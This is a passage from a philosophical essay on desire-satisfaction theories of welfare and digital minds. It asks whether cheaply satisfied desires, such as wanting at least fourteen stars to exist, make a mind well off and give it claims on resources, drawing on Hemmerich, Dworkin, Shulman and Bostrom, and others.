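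Hemmerich's second reason is the case of Anna, a depressed woman who has lost all her desires except the desire to lie in bed all day, which she does. Anti-frustrationism gives her the highest possible score because none of her desires are frustrated, and proportionalism does so because all of them are satisfied. On totalism and differentialism, her welfare is positive but low because she has so little satisfaction.

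The third reason is a case about a prisoner, Beth, who strongly desires to be free. She could escape through a tunnel and would probably succeed, or she could take a pill that would certainly remove her desire for freedom. Under anti-frustrationism, she should take the pill, because losing a frustrated desire is as good as satisfying it and the pill carries no risk of failure. Hemmerich finds this absurd, and says that none of the other three rules implies it.

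But proportionalism can have the same problem. Suppose Beth's desire for freedom has a strength of 50, she has a 95 per cent chance of escaping, and her other desires have a total strength of 100 and are 98 per cent satisfied wherever she is. If she takes the pill, she scores 0.98. If she tries to escape, her expected score is (98 + 47.5) ÷ 150 = 0.97, so she should take the pill. Few prisoners have desires this well satisfied, but anyone who rejects anti-frustrationism because of Anna and Beth has reason to reject proportionalism as well. That leaves totalism and differentialism, the two rules on which the digital mind does best.

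Hemmerich thinks looking for a fifth rule won't help. If a rule doesn't count new satisfied desires as a benefit, it is hard to see how anything could make Anna better off, since she has no frustrated desires to satisfy. If a rule does count them, it will have trouble with Gertrude's case.

### Making satisfied desires

Perhaps we don't benefit anyone by giving them desires that the world already satisfies. In *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, Dietz (2023) distinguishes proactive desire theories, on which acquiring a new satisfied desire benefits us, from reactive theories, on which we benefit only when we get what we already want. He illustrates the appeal of the reactive view with an example from Fehige. Someone paints the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red, then gives Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. This doesn't seem to benefit Kate.

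Heathwood's example of the harmless hobby suggests the opposite. Death also seems bad for a newborn baby, although the baby has no desires yet about the decades it would lose.

Dietz argues that the reactive view is hard to turn into a workable theory. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want to own a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Buying her the book now seems to benefit her, even if the hypnosis did not. It also seems that a bystander who knew the hypnotist's plan could benefit her by ordering the book in advance. So we have to count the implanted desire once it exists, or once it is certain to exist, while denying that creating it was a benefit.

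One solution makes welfare relative to a point of view and excludes a desire only from the point of view of someone deciding whether to create it. The bystander can then say that the book benefits the woman, but the hypnotist can't claim to benefit her by making her want it. Dietz thinks this gives up too much, because there would no longer be a single answer to how well her life goes. Under this solution, a digital mind's designers couldn't count the million desires when deciding whether to install them, but everyone else could, and so could the designers afterwards.

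The reactive view faces a further difficulty with a digital mind that has its desires from its first moment. Kate had other desires before she took the pill, so we can complain that the pill altered her to suit the tree. The digital mind never wanted anything else, so the desire for fourteen stars is one of the desires it "already" has. Anyone who agrees with Dietz that satisfying an implanted desire benefits the woman should find it hard to deny that the stars benefit the mind.

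### How many desires is that?

The example stipulates that the mind has a million desires. Suppose it wants at least fourteen stars to exist, and also at least thirteen, at least twelve, and so on. We could count these as fourteen desires or as one. If the series started from a million, a single fact about the number of stars could satisfy every desire in it. Hemmerich uses a similar series to make Gertrude's case more absurd. After the desire to live past 70, she forms desires to live past 65, 60 and 55, and each one seems to make her better off.

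Hemmerich argues that entailment isn't a sufficient reason to merge two desires, so the fact that living past 70 entails living past 65 doesn't by itself show that we should count only one desire. In Hemmerich's example, Halima is adopting a girl called Irene. She wants to care for Irene as her child, and she has also always wanted to be a mother. Satisfying the first desire entails satisfying the second, yet each seems to benefit her independently.

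On a functionalist view, we could sometimes tell from a mind's behaviour whether it has one desire or two. Suppose only fourteen stars are left and one burns out. A mind that only wanted there to be at least fourteen would stop caring about the rest, while a mind that also wanted there to be at least thirteen would try to protect them. But no behaviour could reveal a desire that 396 + 575 equal 971. Since the sum is the same whatever the mind does, the desire adds the same amount to the value of every option, and, as Shulman and Bostrom note, adding a constant to all of an individual's utilities doesn't affect any choice. So if desires are only what we need to explain choices, there may be no fact about how many such desires a mind has. Someone who thinks, as Barrett does, that the strength of a desire is a basic psychological fact can say that there is a fact about the number, although it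 might be very hard to discover.

Merging the million desires into one with a strength of 1,000,000 would make no difference, because all four rules depend on the strength of desires, not their number. But if the mind has only one desire about the stars, with a strength of 1, it scores 501 on totalism, about 0.5 on proportionalism and 1 on differentialism. The person then scores higher on all three.

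We would also have to count the person's desires as finely as the mind's. If the mind gets separate credit for each number of stars, a woman of 80 who wanted a long life should get credit for each birthday she wanted to reach. Lukas thinks we have millions or billions of desires over a lifetime. If many of them are present at once, 1,000 is far too low a figure for the person, and the mind's lead under totalism and differentialism may come mostly from counting its desires more finely than hers.

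## Which restrictions would stop a digital mind from gaining welfare cheaply?

However finely we count the million desires about the world, they add to the mind's welfare only if such desires count at all. A scope restriction could exclude them. But whoever designs a digital mind also decides what it will want, and could choose desires that pass whichever restriction turns out to be correct. To see how easy this would be, we can try each restriction on five desires that cost almost nothing to satisfy:

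- (a) that at least fourteen stars exist;
- (b) that someone press a certain button;
- (c) to live in a galaxy with at least fourteen stars;
- (d) to have been running for more than five seconds;
- (e) to press another button itself.

The first two desires are close to Shulman and Bostrom's examples. Suppose the galaxy has plenty of stars, the mind has been running for an hour, and somebody else will press the button in (b) whatever the mind does. The table shows which desires count. "Can" means a desire counts if the designer builds the mind in the right way.

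| Restriction | (a) Stars exist | (b) Someone presses a button | (c) Living in a galaxy with fourteen stars | (d) Having run for over five seconds | (e) Pressing a button itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence restriction | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Success Theory | No | No | No, if Parfit is right about repackaging | Yes | Yes |
| Aims condition | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Own-sake view | Can | Can | Can | Can | Can |
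| Awareness requirement | Can | Can | Can | Can | Can |
| Genuine attraction | Can | Can | Can | Can | Can |

### Why each desire passes or fails

Overvold's existence restriction excludes (a) and (b) because there can be stars, and people can press buttons, when the mind does not exist. The other three pass. Nothing can live in a galaxy, or press a button, without existing. Nor can anything have been running up to now unless it exists now. (If the mind only wanted it to be true that it once ran for five seconds, this would still be true after someone deleted it, so the desire would fail. A designer would just have to word the desire carefully.)

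The Success Theory also excludes (c), provided Parfit can explain why wanting to live in a world where the stranger is cured isn't really a desire about one's own life. Desire (c) likewise recasts (a) as a desire to live in a certain kind of world. But the mind's age is clearly a fact about its own life. Hemmerich says a desire to live past the age of five is self-regarding on any plausible account. He adds that counting only desires about one's life as a whole, another option Parfit discussed, wouldn't help, because the length of a life is a fact about the whole of it.

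An aims condition counts only desires for things the mind tries to bring about. This leaves only (e), because the mind can do nothing about the stars, its operators keep it running, and somebody else presses the button in (b). If the mind set out to make sure that someone pressed the button, that would also become one of its aims, but the mind would then have to do something to achieve it.

So an aims condition stops the mind from gaining welfare through things that would happen anyway, but the mind could still gain welfare easily. Software could press a simulated button a thousand times a second, and if each press were a separate aim, the mind would achieve a million aims in under 17 minutes. We could reply that achievements are worth little when they take little effort or sacrifice, but each way of measuring effort or sacrifice has problems. The aims condition also implies that a wife's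 fidelity doesn't benefit her husband if he never had to do anything to secure it.

On Barrett's view, any of the five desires counts if the mind has it for the mind's own sake. Barrett could call such a desire about the stars pointless, as he did with the desire of someone who wanted, for their own sake, a stranger to be cured but felt no connection with the stranger. But a designer could build a mind that does feel a connection with the stars. Even if we dismiss that mind's desire as worthless, it is harder to dismiss a desire to have gone on existing, which people commonly have for their own sake.

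The designer could meet Forrester's awareness requirement by making the mind conscious and giving it a star catalogue and a clock. Forrester also requires us to be aware that we have the desire. He considers this a weak condition because people nearly always know what they want, but a designer might have to build in this self-knowledge. The need for awareness could still limit how much the mind gains. If it can consciously attend to only ten satisfied desires at a time, each of strength 1, it gains 10 at any moment rather than a million. Perhaps it could avoid the limit by thinking "everything I want about the universe is so", but it isn't clear whether that would make it aware of each satisfaction or only of one general fact.

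The genuine-attraction view requires that the stars appeal to the mind. This can exclude a desire that shows up only in what someone would choose, like the museum visitor's desire not to be eaten by a dinosaur. But Hemmerich points out that his desire for Euler's identity to be true looks like attraction, not a disposition to act, since it isn't clear how anyone would act to make an equation true. Many other desires that the world already satisfies may also consist only of attraction, because there is nothing to do about them.

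Requiring people to have reasons for their desires wouldn't help much either. Hemmerich considers Donald Bruckner's proposal that a desire counts only if the person could give a reason for it when asked. Hemmerich can give one, that Euler's identity is beautiful, and a digital mind could say the same about a starry sky.

### Without the desires about the world

In the earlier example, the existence restriction and the Success Theory both exclude the mind's million desires about the world. Only its 100 desires about itself still count. Each has strength 10, and half are satisfied.

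| Rule | Mind, counting every desire | Mind, without desires about the world | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 1,000,500 | 500 | 6,000 |
| Proportionalism | about 0.9995 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Differentialism | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Anti-frustrationism | −500 | −500 | −4,000 |

The person now does better than the mind on the first three rules. For a fair comparison, we should also remove her desires about the world. Suppose these are a tenth of her desires and, like the rest, 60 per cent of them are satisfied. Her score then drops to 5,400 on totalism and 1,800 on differentialism and stays at 0.6 on proportionalism, so she is still ahead on all three. Anti-frustrationism gives the mind the same score as before, because it doesn't count satisfied desires as benefits.

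The restriction removes easily produced harms too. On differentialism, a mind with a million desires for things like there being *fewer* than fourteen stars scored −1,000,000. Once those desires are excluded, it also scores 0.

### Putting the total back

However, the designer can replace the excluded desires with desires about the mind itself, as Hemmerich's example of Gertrude shows. He wanted a desire that the usual restrictions wouldn't exclude, so it had to be one that is about the person's own life, that she would keep if fully informed, that isn't a way of settling for less, and that wouldn't seem pointless if she had formed it earlier. The desire to live past 70 meets all these conditions. Someone might want this for its own sake because they think a good life has to reach a certain length. But Gertrude forms the desire only at 80, and then adds desires to live past 65 and past 60.

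A digital mind could do the same much faster. Suppose that at the end of its nth second, it forms a desire of strength 1 to have been running for at least n seconds. After about eleven and a half days, it has a million such desires, all of which are satisfied and pass both the existence restriction and the Success Theory. Its scores on the four rules are 1,000,500, about 0.9995, 1,000,000 and −500, the same as when the desires about the world counted. If it formed a desire every millisecond, this would take less than 17 minutes.

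We might say that these are all one desire to have existed for a long time. The designer could then choose desires about separate events. For instance, the mind could add a million different pairs of numbers and want to have added each pair. These desires are harder to merge, because having added 2 and 3 doesn't entail having added 4 and 7, but they look pointless.

To avoid both objections, the designer needs many desires that are about separate things and worth having. Suppose the mind is an assistant that has helped a million people. It reviews its records and forms, for each person, a desire to have helped them. Each desire is about the mind's own conduct, concerns a separate event, is clearly not pointless, and is satisfied as soon as the mind forms it. These desires resemble the desire of Choo's Helen to have sung well at university more than they resemble Gertrude's. Anyone who agrees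 with Choo that Helen benefits if she did sing well should find it hard to deny that the assistant benefits from having helped people, though they may hesitate to say that it benefits a million times over.

Hemmerich considers one more reply, that people might be averse to having trivially satisfied desires. If so, gaining one would also frustrate something they want. He doubts that many people have this aversion, and thinks that enough trivially satisfied desires could outweigh it anyway. If the mind had this aversion with a strength of 1,000, its million satisfied desires would still give it a net welfare of 999,000 on differentialism. Its designer could also leave the aversion out.

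### Banning desires that would be satisfied anyway

Since restricting what desires are about doesn't work, we might instead exclude easy satisfactions directly. The simplest restriction excludes only trivially satisfied desires, so Dorothy's desire to live past 50 can count if she forms it a second before her fiftieth birthday, but not if she forms it a second after. A designer could get around this restriction by having the digital mind form each desire a millisecond before it is satisfied.

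A wider ban also covers desires that will almost certainly come true without anyone acting to fulfil them. This treats both versions of Dorothy alike, but it counts Eve's desire to see her friend Florence only if they have arranged to meet, not if they are about to meet by chance on leaving a train. Hemmerich considers dropping the condition about people's actions, so that the ban covers every desire that is almost certain to come true. Then Eve doesn't benefit in either case. She also wouldn't benefit from eating her favourite lunch, however much she wanted it, if she was practically sure to get it.

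A better version would exclude a desire when the outcome would have occurred even if the person hadn't wanted it. Hemmerich doesn't discuss this version, but it is closer to our worry about the digital mind. This version excludes (a) to (d) but not (e). Dorothy would have lived past 50 whatever she wanted, so her desire doesn't count under either version. Hemmerich's desire for lunch does count, assuming he wouldn't have bought it without wanting it.

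But Eve still gets no benefit from meeting Florence on the train, and the ban has worse results in other cases. Suppose a man wants his wife to love him. She does, and would even if he didn't care. The ban implies that her love doesn't benefit him, although it would have if she loved him only because he wanted her to. It also implies that a patient who wants to recover, and does, doesn't benefit from getting what she wants if her doctors would have treated her just as well had she not cared whether she lived.

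We would also have to decide whether the ban covers frustrated desires. If it covered only satisfied ones, a mind that wanted there to be fewer than fourteen stars would suffer the full loss of welfare, while one that wanted at least fourteen would gain nothing. But if it covered both, a prisoner's frustrated desire to be free wouldn't lower his welfare unless the desire affected whether he was free.

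We could try to keep counting the husband's and the patient's desires by excluding only desires that someone installed *because* the world already satisfied them. Two digital minds with the same desires in the same world could then have very different levels of welfare only because their designers had different motives. That is hard to accept on a desire theory, which was supposed to make welfare depend on what someone wants and whether they get it.

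### If every desire counts

Lukas wouldn't exclude any of these desires. On his theory, the mind with a million satisfied desires about the world is extremely well off. He said that the stranger's cure seems irrelevant to Parfit's welfare because it affects almost nothing Parfit wants, so the benefit is too small for us to notice. He can't use that explanation to make the digital mind's welfare easier to believe in, because its benefit would be large.

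The digital mind's desires about the world have a total strength of 1,000,000 and its desires about itself a total strength of 1,000, so the world accounts for about 99.9 per cent of what it cares about. Satisfying any one desire about the world still adds only a tiny amount, but on Lukas's theory the combined benefit of satisfying them all is enormous. If it still seems to us that the mind gains nothing, the reason can't be that the benefit is too small to notice.

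He could answer that our intuitions come from thinking about people and are unreliable for a mind so unlike us. That may be right, but it differs from the explanation he gave. He also said that odd verdicts about very improbable people don't count against a theory, but this is less reassuring when somebody could deliberately build an equally improbable mind.

There is also some reason to count such a mind's desires about the world. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI* thinks it plausible that many AI minds will care mainly about the external world rather than their own internal states, and therefore objects to disregarding their values. If a digital mind cared only about curing diseases, the Success Theory could imply that whether those diseases were cured had no bearing on how well its life went.

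(A Success Theorist could say that we should respect the mind's values even if satisfying them does it no good. We can have reasons to do what someone wants that have nothing to do with their welfare, as when we carry out a dead person's wishes.)

Someone replies to the commenter with a short program that we can interpret as wanting to print as many different primes as possible, and no other numbers. Shutting it off or making it print a 4 doesn't seem bad. A natural explanation is that the program doesn't really want anything, or that it feels nothing about what it wants. Few people would say the reason is that its desires are about numbers.

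### Does the mind have to feel anything?

The prime-printing program suggests a different kind of restriction, one on which beings can have welfare. According to *Mind and Value*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, it is doubtful that any existing AI system has moral standing if that requires consciousness, but some may well have it already if a thin kind of desire is enough.

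Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that an AI system can have welfare without being conscious. They focus on language agents, which combine a language model with a memory, goals and a procedure for making plans. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues placed in Smallville, a simulated town, in 2023. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and used their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that this agent wanted the party, at least in the behavioural sense that Heathwood distinguished from attraction.

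They can avoid saying the same about the prime-printing program. They doubt that earthworms have beliefs or desires, because there are probably simpler explanations of what earthworms do. There is certainly a simpler explanation of what a few lines of code do. This reasoning wouldn't help with the digital mind in our example, which might still want fourteen stars no matter how sophisticated it was.

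They get from desires to welfare with a principle they call Simple Connection. It holds that anything that can have the things that are good for welfare subjects is itself a welfare subject. If satisfied desires are good for us, and the Smallville agent can have satisfied desires, then it has welfare. A critic could reply that satisfied desires benefit only conscious beings. Lee argues in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* that consciousness is what makes something capable of being better or worse off.

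Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a philosophical zombie that gains a single experience, of an unchanging white visual field. They think that if the zombie's satisfied desires didn't benefit it before, gaining this experience shouldn't change that, and neither should gaining a constant feeling of mild pleasure. If being conscious were enough to make all of a being's satisfied desires count, then adding the white field to an unconscious digital mind with a million satisfied desires would raise its welfare on totalism from zero to 1,000,500.

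Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that these are the wrong kinds of experience. He thinks welfare requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so the white field makes no difference. Mild pleasure would make the zombie a welfare subject, but the pleasure is unrelated to what it wants. Veit asks us to imagine an AI that wants to help us, feels motivated to help, and feels satisfied when it succeeds. He thinks we would agree that this AI benefits from getting what it wants.

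Veit also argues that a desire matters to your welfare only if you have experienced it at least once. Suppose you learned that you had been unconsciously working toward a goal that held no conscious attraction for you. Veit doesn't think achieving it would make you better off, because the desire would be alien to you. His restriction still allows satisfied desires to benefit us while we sleep, a possibility Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had used to argue against requiring consciousness.

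Veit's limit would exclude a million desires that are stored in a file and that the mind never experiences. But if the mind is sentient, the designer can meet the limit by having it experience each desire once. At a thousand desires a second, that again takes less than 17 minutes. Veit leaves open whether satisfying a desire must always bring pleasure. If it needn't, the stars could go on benefiting the mind for as long as it kept the desires, even if it never thought about stars again.

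### Emotion without consciousness

Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, agrees with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that an unconscious being could have welfare, but thinks their view makes welfare too easy to have. Many philosophers believe that companies literally have goals, but it is hard to believe that a company matters for its own sake, and Mogensen points out that we don't feel sympathy for Samsung.

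(Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to exclude companies in another way. They suggest that a company is like a marionette, because whatever it does depends on what its employees think it is doing. If Microsoft sues Google, for example, some lawyer has to file the papers on Microsoft's behalf.)

Mogensen follows Heathwood in counting only desires for things that attract us. As an example of someone acting without such a desire, he cites the first President Bush, who said of a budget compromise, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to." Mogensen thinks attraction involves a positive emotion or similar state toward the thing we want, or at least a disposition to have one. Companies have no such states, so on this view getting what they want doesn't benefit them.

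This seems to make consciousness necessary after all, because emotions are usually felt, but Mogensen argues that some emotions may be unconscious. In experiments by Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge, people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces didn't change how participants said they felt, but they did change how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank. Some critics suspect that the faces caused conscious feelings too slight or short-lived for participants to notice. Even if the faces caused no conscious feelings, we can't learn much from such weak reactions about whether unconscious emotions matter to welfare.

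Mogensen considers a stronger case, Kagan's story of a planet of robots that have families and make art but are not conscious. You capture a small robot and are about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs you to stop. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to continue, and concludes that being agents with preferences about themselves is enough to make harming the robots wrong. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong to continue, but he points out that companies also seem to be agents in that sense, and breaking one up doesn't disturb us as the robot case does. He thinks we are responding to the mother's desperation.

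He rightly puts little weight on the story. It is very hard to imagine a desperate mother without imagining that she feels desperate, so we may just be failing to picture the robots as unconscious.

Mogensen also thinks consciousness isn't enough for welfare if satisfied desires are the only thing that makes a life good. David Chalmers describes beings who are conscious and have serious intellectual and moral goals, but take no pleasure in achieving them and don't suffer when they fail. Mogensen denies that satisfied desires benefit such beings if they have no emotional states at all, though he allows that we might owe them respect for other reasons. A conscious digital mind that was completely indifferent to the stars would therefore gain nothing from their survival, however strongly it was disposed to protect them.

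The difficulty of giving a digital mind the right emotions depends on what emotions are. Many theories hold that they involve sensing the state of one's own body, such as a racing heart. If so, a language model with no body, and no representation of one, can't be attracted to anything in the sense that matters, even if it shows signs of consciousness. But Mogensen also raises the possibility that these theories describe only how emotions work in living things. And even if a digital mind does need something like a body to monitor, one might be enough for all million desires. Mogensen counts a disposition to have an emotion, so the mind wouldn't have to be pleased about a million things at once.

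Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest an account of attraction that doesn't mention emotion. On this account, a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it reaches the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, but not when it acts from something like habit or addiction. The mind could then be attracted to pressing a button itself. The account's implications for the stars are less clear, since wanting them to exist gives the mind nothing to do. Requiring all attraction to involve reasoning toward an action would exclude desires (a), (c) and (d), but it would also mean that someone who hopes for sunshine on her wedding day isn't attracted to it.

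The talk *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* offers two other theories of which desires are genuine. On both, AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all. If either theory is correct, the attraction requirement might still exclude particular desires, such as compulsions, but it wouldn't prevent digital minds in general from benefiting when they get what they want.

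## Would such satisfactions give digital minds a claim on resources?

Even if the digital mind with a million satisfied desires about the world is extremely well off, it doesn't follow that we should give it anything. Its welfare is high because the stars exist, and they will go on existing whether we give the mind all our electricity or none. How strong a claim someone has on a resource depends at least partly on how much better off the resource would make them, and we can't infer that from their high level of welfare.

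The efficiency that makes a mind a super-beneficiary, in Shulman and Bostrom's sense, could be the welfare it has gained relative to the cost of building it, or the welfare it would gain from the next unit of electricity. A mind may be very efficient by the first measure but gain very little from more electricity. Shulman and Bostrom don't separate the two measures when they discuss easily satisfied preferences.

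On differentialism, the mind in our earlier comparison scored 1,000,000 and the person scored 2,000. Suppose we have one spare unit of electricity. The mind could use it to satisfy one more of its desires about itself, and the person could use it to satisfy two of hers. All three desires have a strength of 10.

| Rule | Mind's gain, counting every desire | Mind's gain, without desires about the world | Person's gain |
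|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Proportionalism | about 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Differentialism | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Anti-frustrationism | 10 | 10 | 20 |

On three of the rules, the person gains twice as much as the mind, and the million desires about the world make no difference. On proportionalism, those desires weaken the mind's claim, because one more satisfied desire is a tiny share of everything the mind wants. The person then gains about 200 times as much as the mind. If we exclude desires about the world, the mind gains five times as much as the person. So on this rule, a scope restriction would shift the electricity from the person to the mind.

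The one important exception is the electricity that keeps the mind running, which also keeps those satisfactions going because the mind has its desires only while it runs. If we measure welfare hour by hour, differentialism makes another hour of the mind's existence worth 500 times as much as another hour of the person's. Without its desires about the world, the mind scores 0, and an extra hour adds nothing. Someone could reply that a satisfied desire benefits us only once, however long it lasts. Unless that is right, the mind's love of the stars gives it a very strong claim to go on existing, but no claim to anything that would make its existence more pleasant.

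### Creating minds and living with them

Satisfactions that take few resources to produce matter most when we are deciding whether to create a mind, since all of its welfare then depends on our decision. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. If each mind has a welfare of 1,000,000 and each human 2,000, using the energy for the minds produces 60,000 times as much welfare as using it for humans. If we exclude the minds' desires about the world, using the energy for them produces no welfare.

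Shulman and Bostrom say that many views on which creating good new lives is important would count a failure to create super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe, because the future would be so much less valuable than it could have been. That may be believable if the missing minds would have had deep friendships and great intellectual achievements, but it is much harder to believe if they would have had only the knowledge that there are at least fourteen stars.

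They also report an argument against creating super-beneficiaries, which they trace to Nicholas Agar. Once such beings existed, they would have the strongest claim to scarce resources, and we might have to give up everything to them. But the argument is weaker against creating minds whose only desire is that the stars exist, because they would need little from us beyond the energy to keep running.

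Another way to resist creating them is to say, with Jan Narveson, that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this principle, on which an act can be good only if it makes some particular person better off, gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post for Arb Research, replies that we can deny that creating happy people is good without accepting the strict version. This seems right, since we could think it bad to leave our successors a ruined planet, whoever they turn out to be, and still see nothing good in adding extra happy people. Shulman and Bostrom mention views on which we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives but no reason to create as many happy ones as possible. On such views,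 we should avoid creating a mind that wants there to be fewer than fourteen stars, but we needn't create one that wants at least fourteen.

Shulman and Bostrom think a simple utilitarian who assumes perfect compliance should transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries once they exist, and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful. Other moral theories don't require this, but ordinary policies could still harm humans. If a government pays everyone the same basic income and digital minds multiply quickly, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. The Arb Research post points out that equal treatment need not mean equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people call this unfair, so a government could pay humans more because they need more.

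Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. For someone who wants to maximise total welfare, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might still find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because a digital economy could be extremely rich. The post criticises them for not explaining the 90 per cent figure, and suggests they may be assuming that extra wealth benefits people less when they already have a lot. Minds that are content with the stars would make the compromise easier, because each needs so little. But someone who wants to maximise total welfare would use any spare power to build more of them.

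### When being well off counts against a mind

Many people think benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. On this view, easily obtained satisfactions can seriously harm a mind.

Suppose the mind's frustrated desires about itself include a strong desire to stop the tedious work its operators give it. If we count its desires about the world, the mind is 500 times better off than the person, so anyone who gives priority to the worse off will help her first. If we exclude such desires for both, the mind scores 0 and the person 1,800, so the mind comes first. Counting desires about the world would therefore give an operator who wanted to ignore the mind's complaints a reason to give it a few million more desires about stars.

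Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, raises a similar problem about people. Suppose we try to make everyone equally successful in achieving the goals they set for themselves. A man with limited talents might choose a modest life because succeeding at something matters so much to him, while another man might choose an almost impossible goal because he values the challenge. We would then have to give the first man far fewer resources than the second. Dworkin thinks this shows that we shouldn't aim at this kind of equality, partly because people differ greatly in how much they care about achieving their goals. The digital mind is in a worse position than the first man, who at least chose his modest goals.

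We could avoid the problem by comparing particular interests instead of overall welfare. In an essay reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992), Scanlon suggests that giving equal consideration to everyone's interests could mean giving priority to the most urgent ones, even over the less urgent interests of more people. The mind's interest in escaping tedious work could then be urgent however many stars there are. Scanlon admits that whether this idea is plausible depends on how we rank interests by urgency, a problem he leaves open.

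### A star that a million minds want left alone

So far, the mind's desires about the world have been satisfied whatever we did. Suppose instead that a million digital minds each have a desire of strength 1 that a particular star be left untouched. Ten thousand people want to use the star for energy, and doing so would satisfy desires with a total strength of 20 for each of them.

On differentialism, using the star makes a difference of 40 to each person, or 400,000 in all, and a difference of 2 to each mind, or 2,000,000 in all, so we should leave the star alone. Using it secretly might not help. On Forrester's view, the minds benefit only while they are aware that the star is untouched. If we deceived them, they would lose that benefit without being aware of any frustration, so the total loss would be 1,000,000 instead of 2,000,000, which is still more than the people would gain.

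None of these minds has to be a super-beneficiary, because their claim depends on how many of them there are. As the Arb Research post says, evidence that digital minds will be numerous isn't evidence that each of them is especially good at turning resources into welfare. But anyone who wanted to save the star could run a million copies of a mind that wanted the same thing. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar problem with voting. If people could duplicate themselves at will, we might make them share their voting power with their copies so that they couldn't win elections that way. A similar rule could make the million copies share the weight of one desire, although that would be harder to justify if each of them really was worse off without the star.

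The existence restriction and the Success Theory would settle the dispute in favour of the people, because on either view using the star wouldn't in itself make the minds worse off. That result is welcome if someone created the minds to win the dispute. But if a mind has watched over the star for a thousand years and cares about nothing else, it seems callous to tell it that it has lost nothing.

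Dworkin describes a person in a similar position. Charles hopes that no distinctive species will ever become extinct, because he thinks the world is worse without them, and not because he or anyone else enjoys looking at them. The government builds a useful dam that wipes out a small fish, the snail darter. Charles cares so little about anything else that he would need a vast sum of public money, which he could spend on lobbying for other species, to be as successful as other people in getting what he wants. Dworkin denies that equality requires the government to pay him this. But he thinks it at least arguable that officials should count Charles's disappointment, perhaps weighted by its intensity, when they decide whether to build the dam. If they face a series of such decisions, perhaps they should defer to Charles at least once.

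If we say this about Charles, we should probably say it about the mind that watched over the star. A Success Theorist could reply that both will be distressed, and that distress is part of a life, but this doesn't help if the mind never hears of the loss or can't feel distress. A Success Theorist could also say, as Parfit suggested about Venice, that someone who has *worked* for a cause has a worse life if it fails. The mind's watch over the star may then count, but a mind that merely wished the star well would still have no complaint.

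Shulman and Bostrom ask whether we could prevent conflicts by building new minds that support certain rights and privileges for humans. Many people would object to engineering children's inclinations in this way, but Shulman and Bostrom see two differences. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no default to leave unchanged. And a digital mind need not have deeper inclinations that conflict with the preferences its programmers choose. It seems even easier to defend giving minds desires that conflict with nobody's, such as a desire for at least fourteen stars instead of one particular star.

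### Counting some desires toward welfare but not in politics

Dworkin distinguishes the question of what welfare is from the question of what equality requires us to make equal, so his treatment of Charles doesn't depend on whether the snail darter's extinction made Charles worse off. We could accept that welfare consists in satisfied desires and still have good reasons not to distribute resources to equalise it. A desire theorist could use the same distinction to let every desire count toward welfare while denying that every desire counts in deciding who gets what.

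In a 1976 essay for The New York Review of Books, Dworkin had already proposed excluding some preferences from political decisions. He defines a *personal* preference as one for your own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities, and an *external* preference as one for the assignment of goods and opportunities to other people. He argues that utilitarians should count only personal preferences if they want to treat people as equals.

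Dworkin's example is a town that can afford a swimming pool or a theatre, but not both. Suppose that 50 people want to use the theatre and 40 want to swim, all equally strongly. (The numbers are not Dworkin's.) Another 20 people don't swim, but want the town to build the pool because they admire athletes. If we count everyone, the pool wins by 60 to 50, because the swimmers have more admirers than the theatregoers. Dworkin calls this a form of double counting, because swimmers benefit from their own preferences and also from those of their supporters.

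This is persuasive when digital minds want things for particular people. Imagine that two patients need the last dose of a medicine, and a thousand digital minds want one of them to recover. It would be unfair to give her the medicine because she has more supporters, even if her recovery would make all of those minds better off. We can say this without deciding whether Parfit benefited from the stranger's cure.

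But Dworkin's argument doesn't obviously apply to the star. The minds don't want anyone to get anything, so their desire is not external as he defined the term in 1976, and nobody's preference counts twice. In 1981 he classed such desires separately, as *impersonal* preferences, which are about things other than anyone's life or situation. Charles's hope for the snail darter is one example. Dworkin would not compensate people when such hopes fail, but he thinks officials arguably should count them when weighing costs and benefits. On that approach, the desires of a million minds could still be enough for officials to save the star.

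Critics have also questioned the double-counting argument. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) objects that it begs the question, since counting an external preference is double counting only if we have already decided that it shouldn't count. The 20 people who admire athletes have one preference each, and it counts once. H. L. A. Hart called leaving out such preferences "undercounting", and Edwin Baker called it "half counting". Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase "double-counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it.

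Another of his arguments concerns political preferences. He says that a utilitarian who thinks everyone's preferences deserve equal weight must think a Nazi's theory of justice is false, and so can't consistently stay neutral about the Nazi's wish that Jews get less. Chang thinks this goes too far, because someone can reject a theory and still count the wishes of people who believe it. But he agrees that such a utilitarian would be in an awkward position, harming some people to satisfy other people's wishes, which rest on false beliefs about justice. Even if this argument works, it doesn't exclude the desire about the star either, since that desire doesn't rest on a theory of justice.

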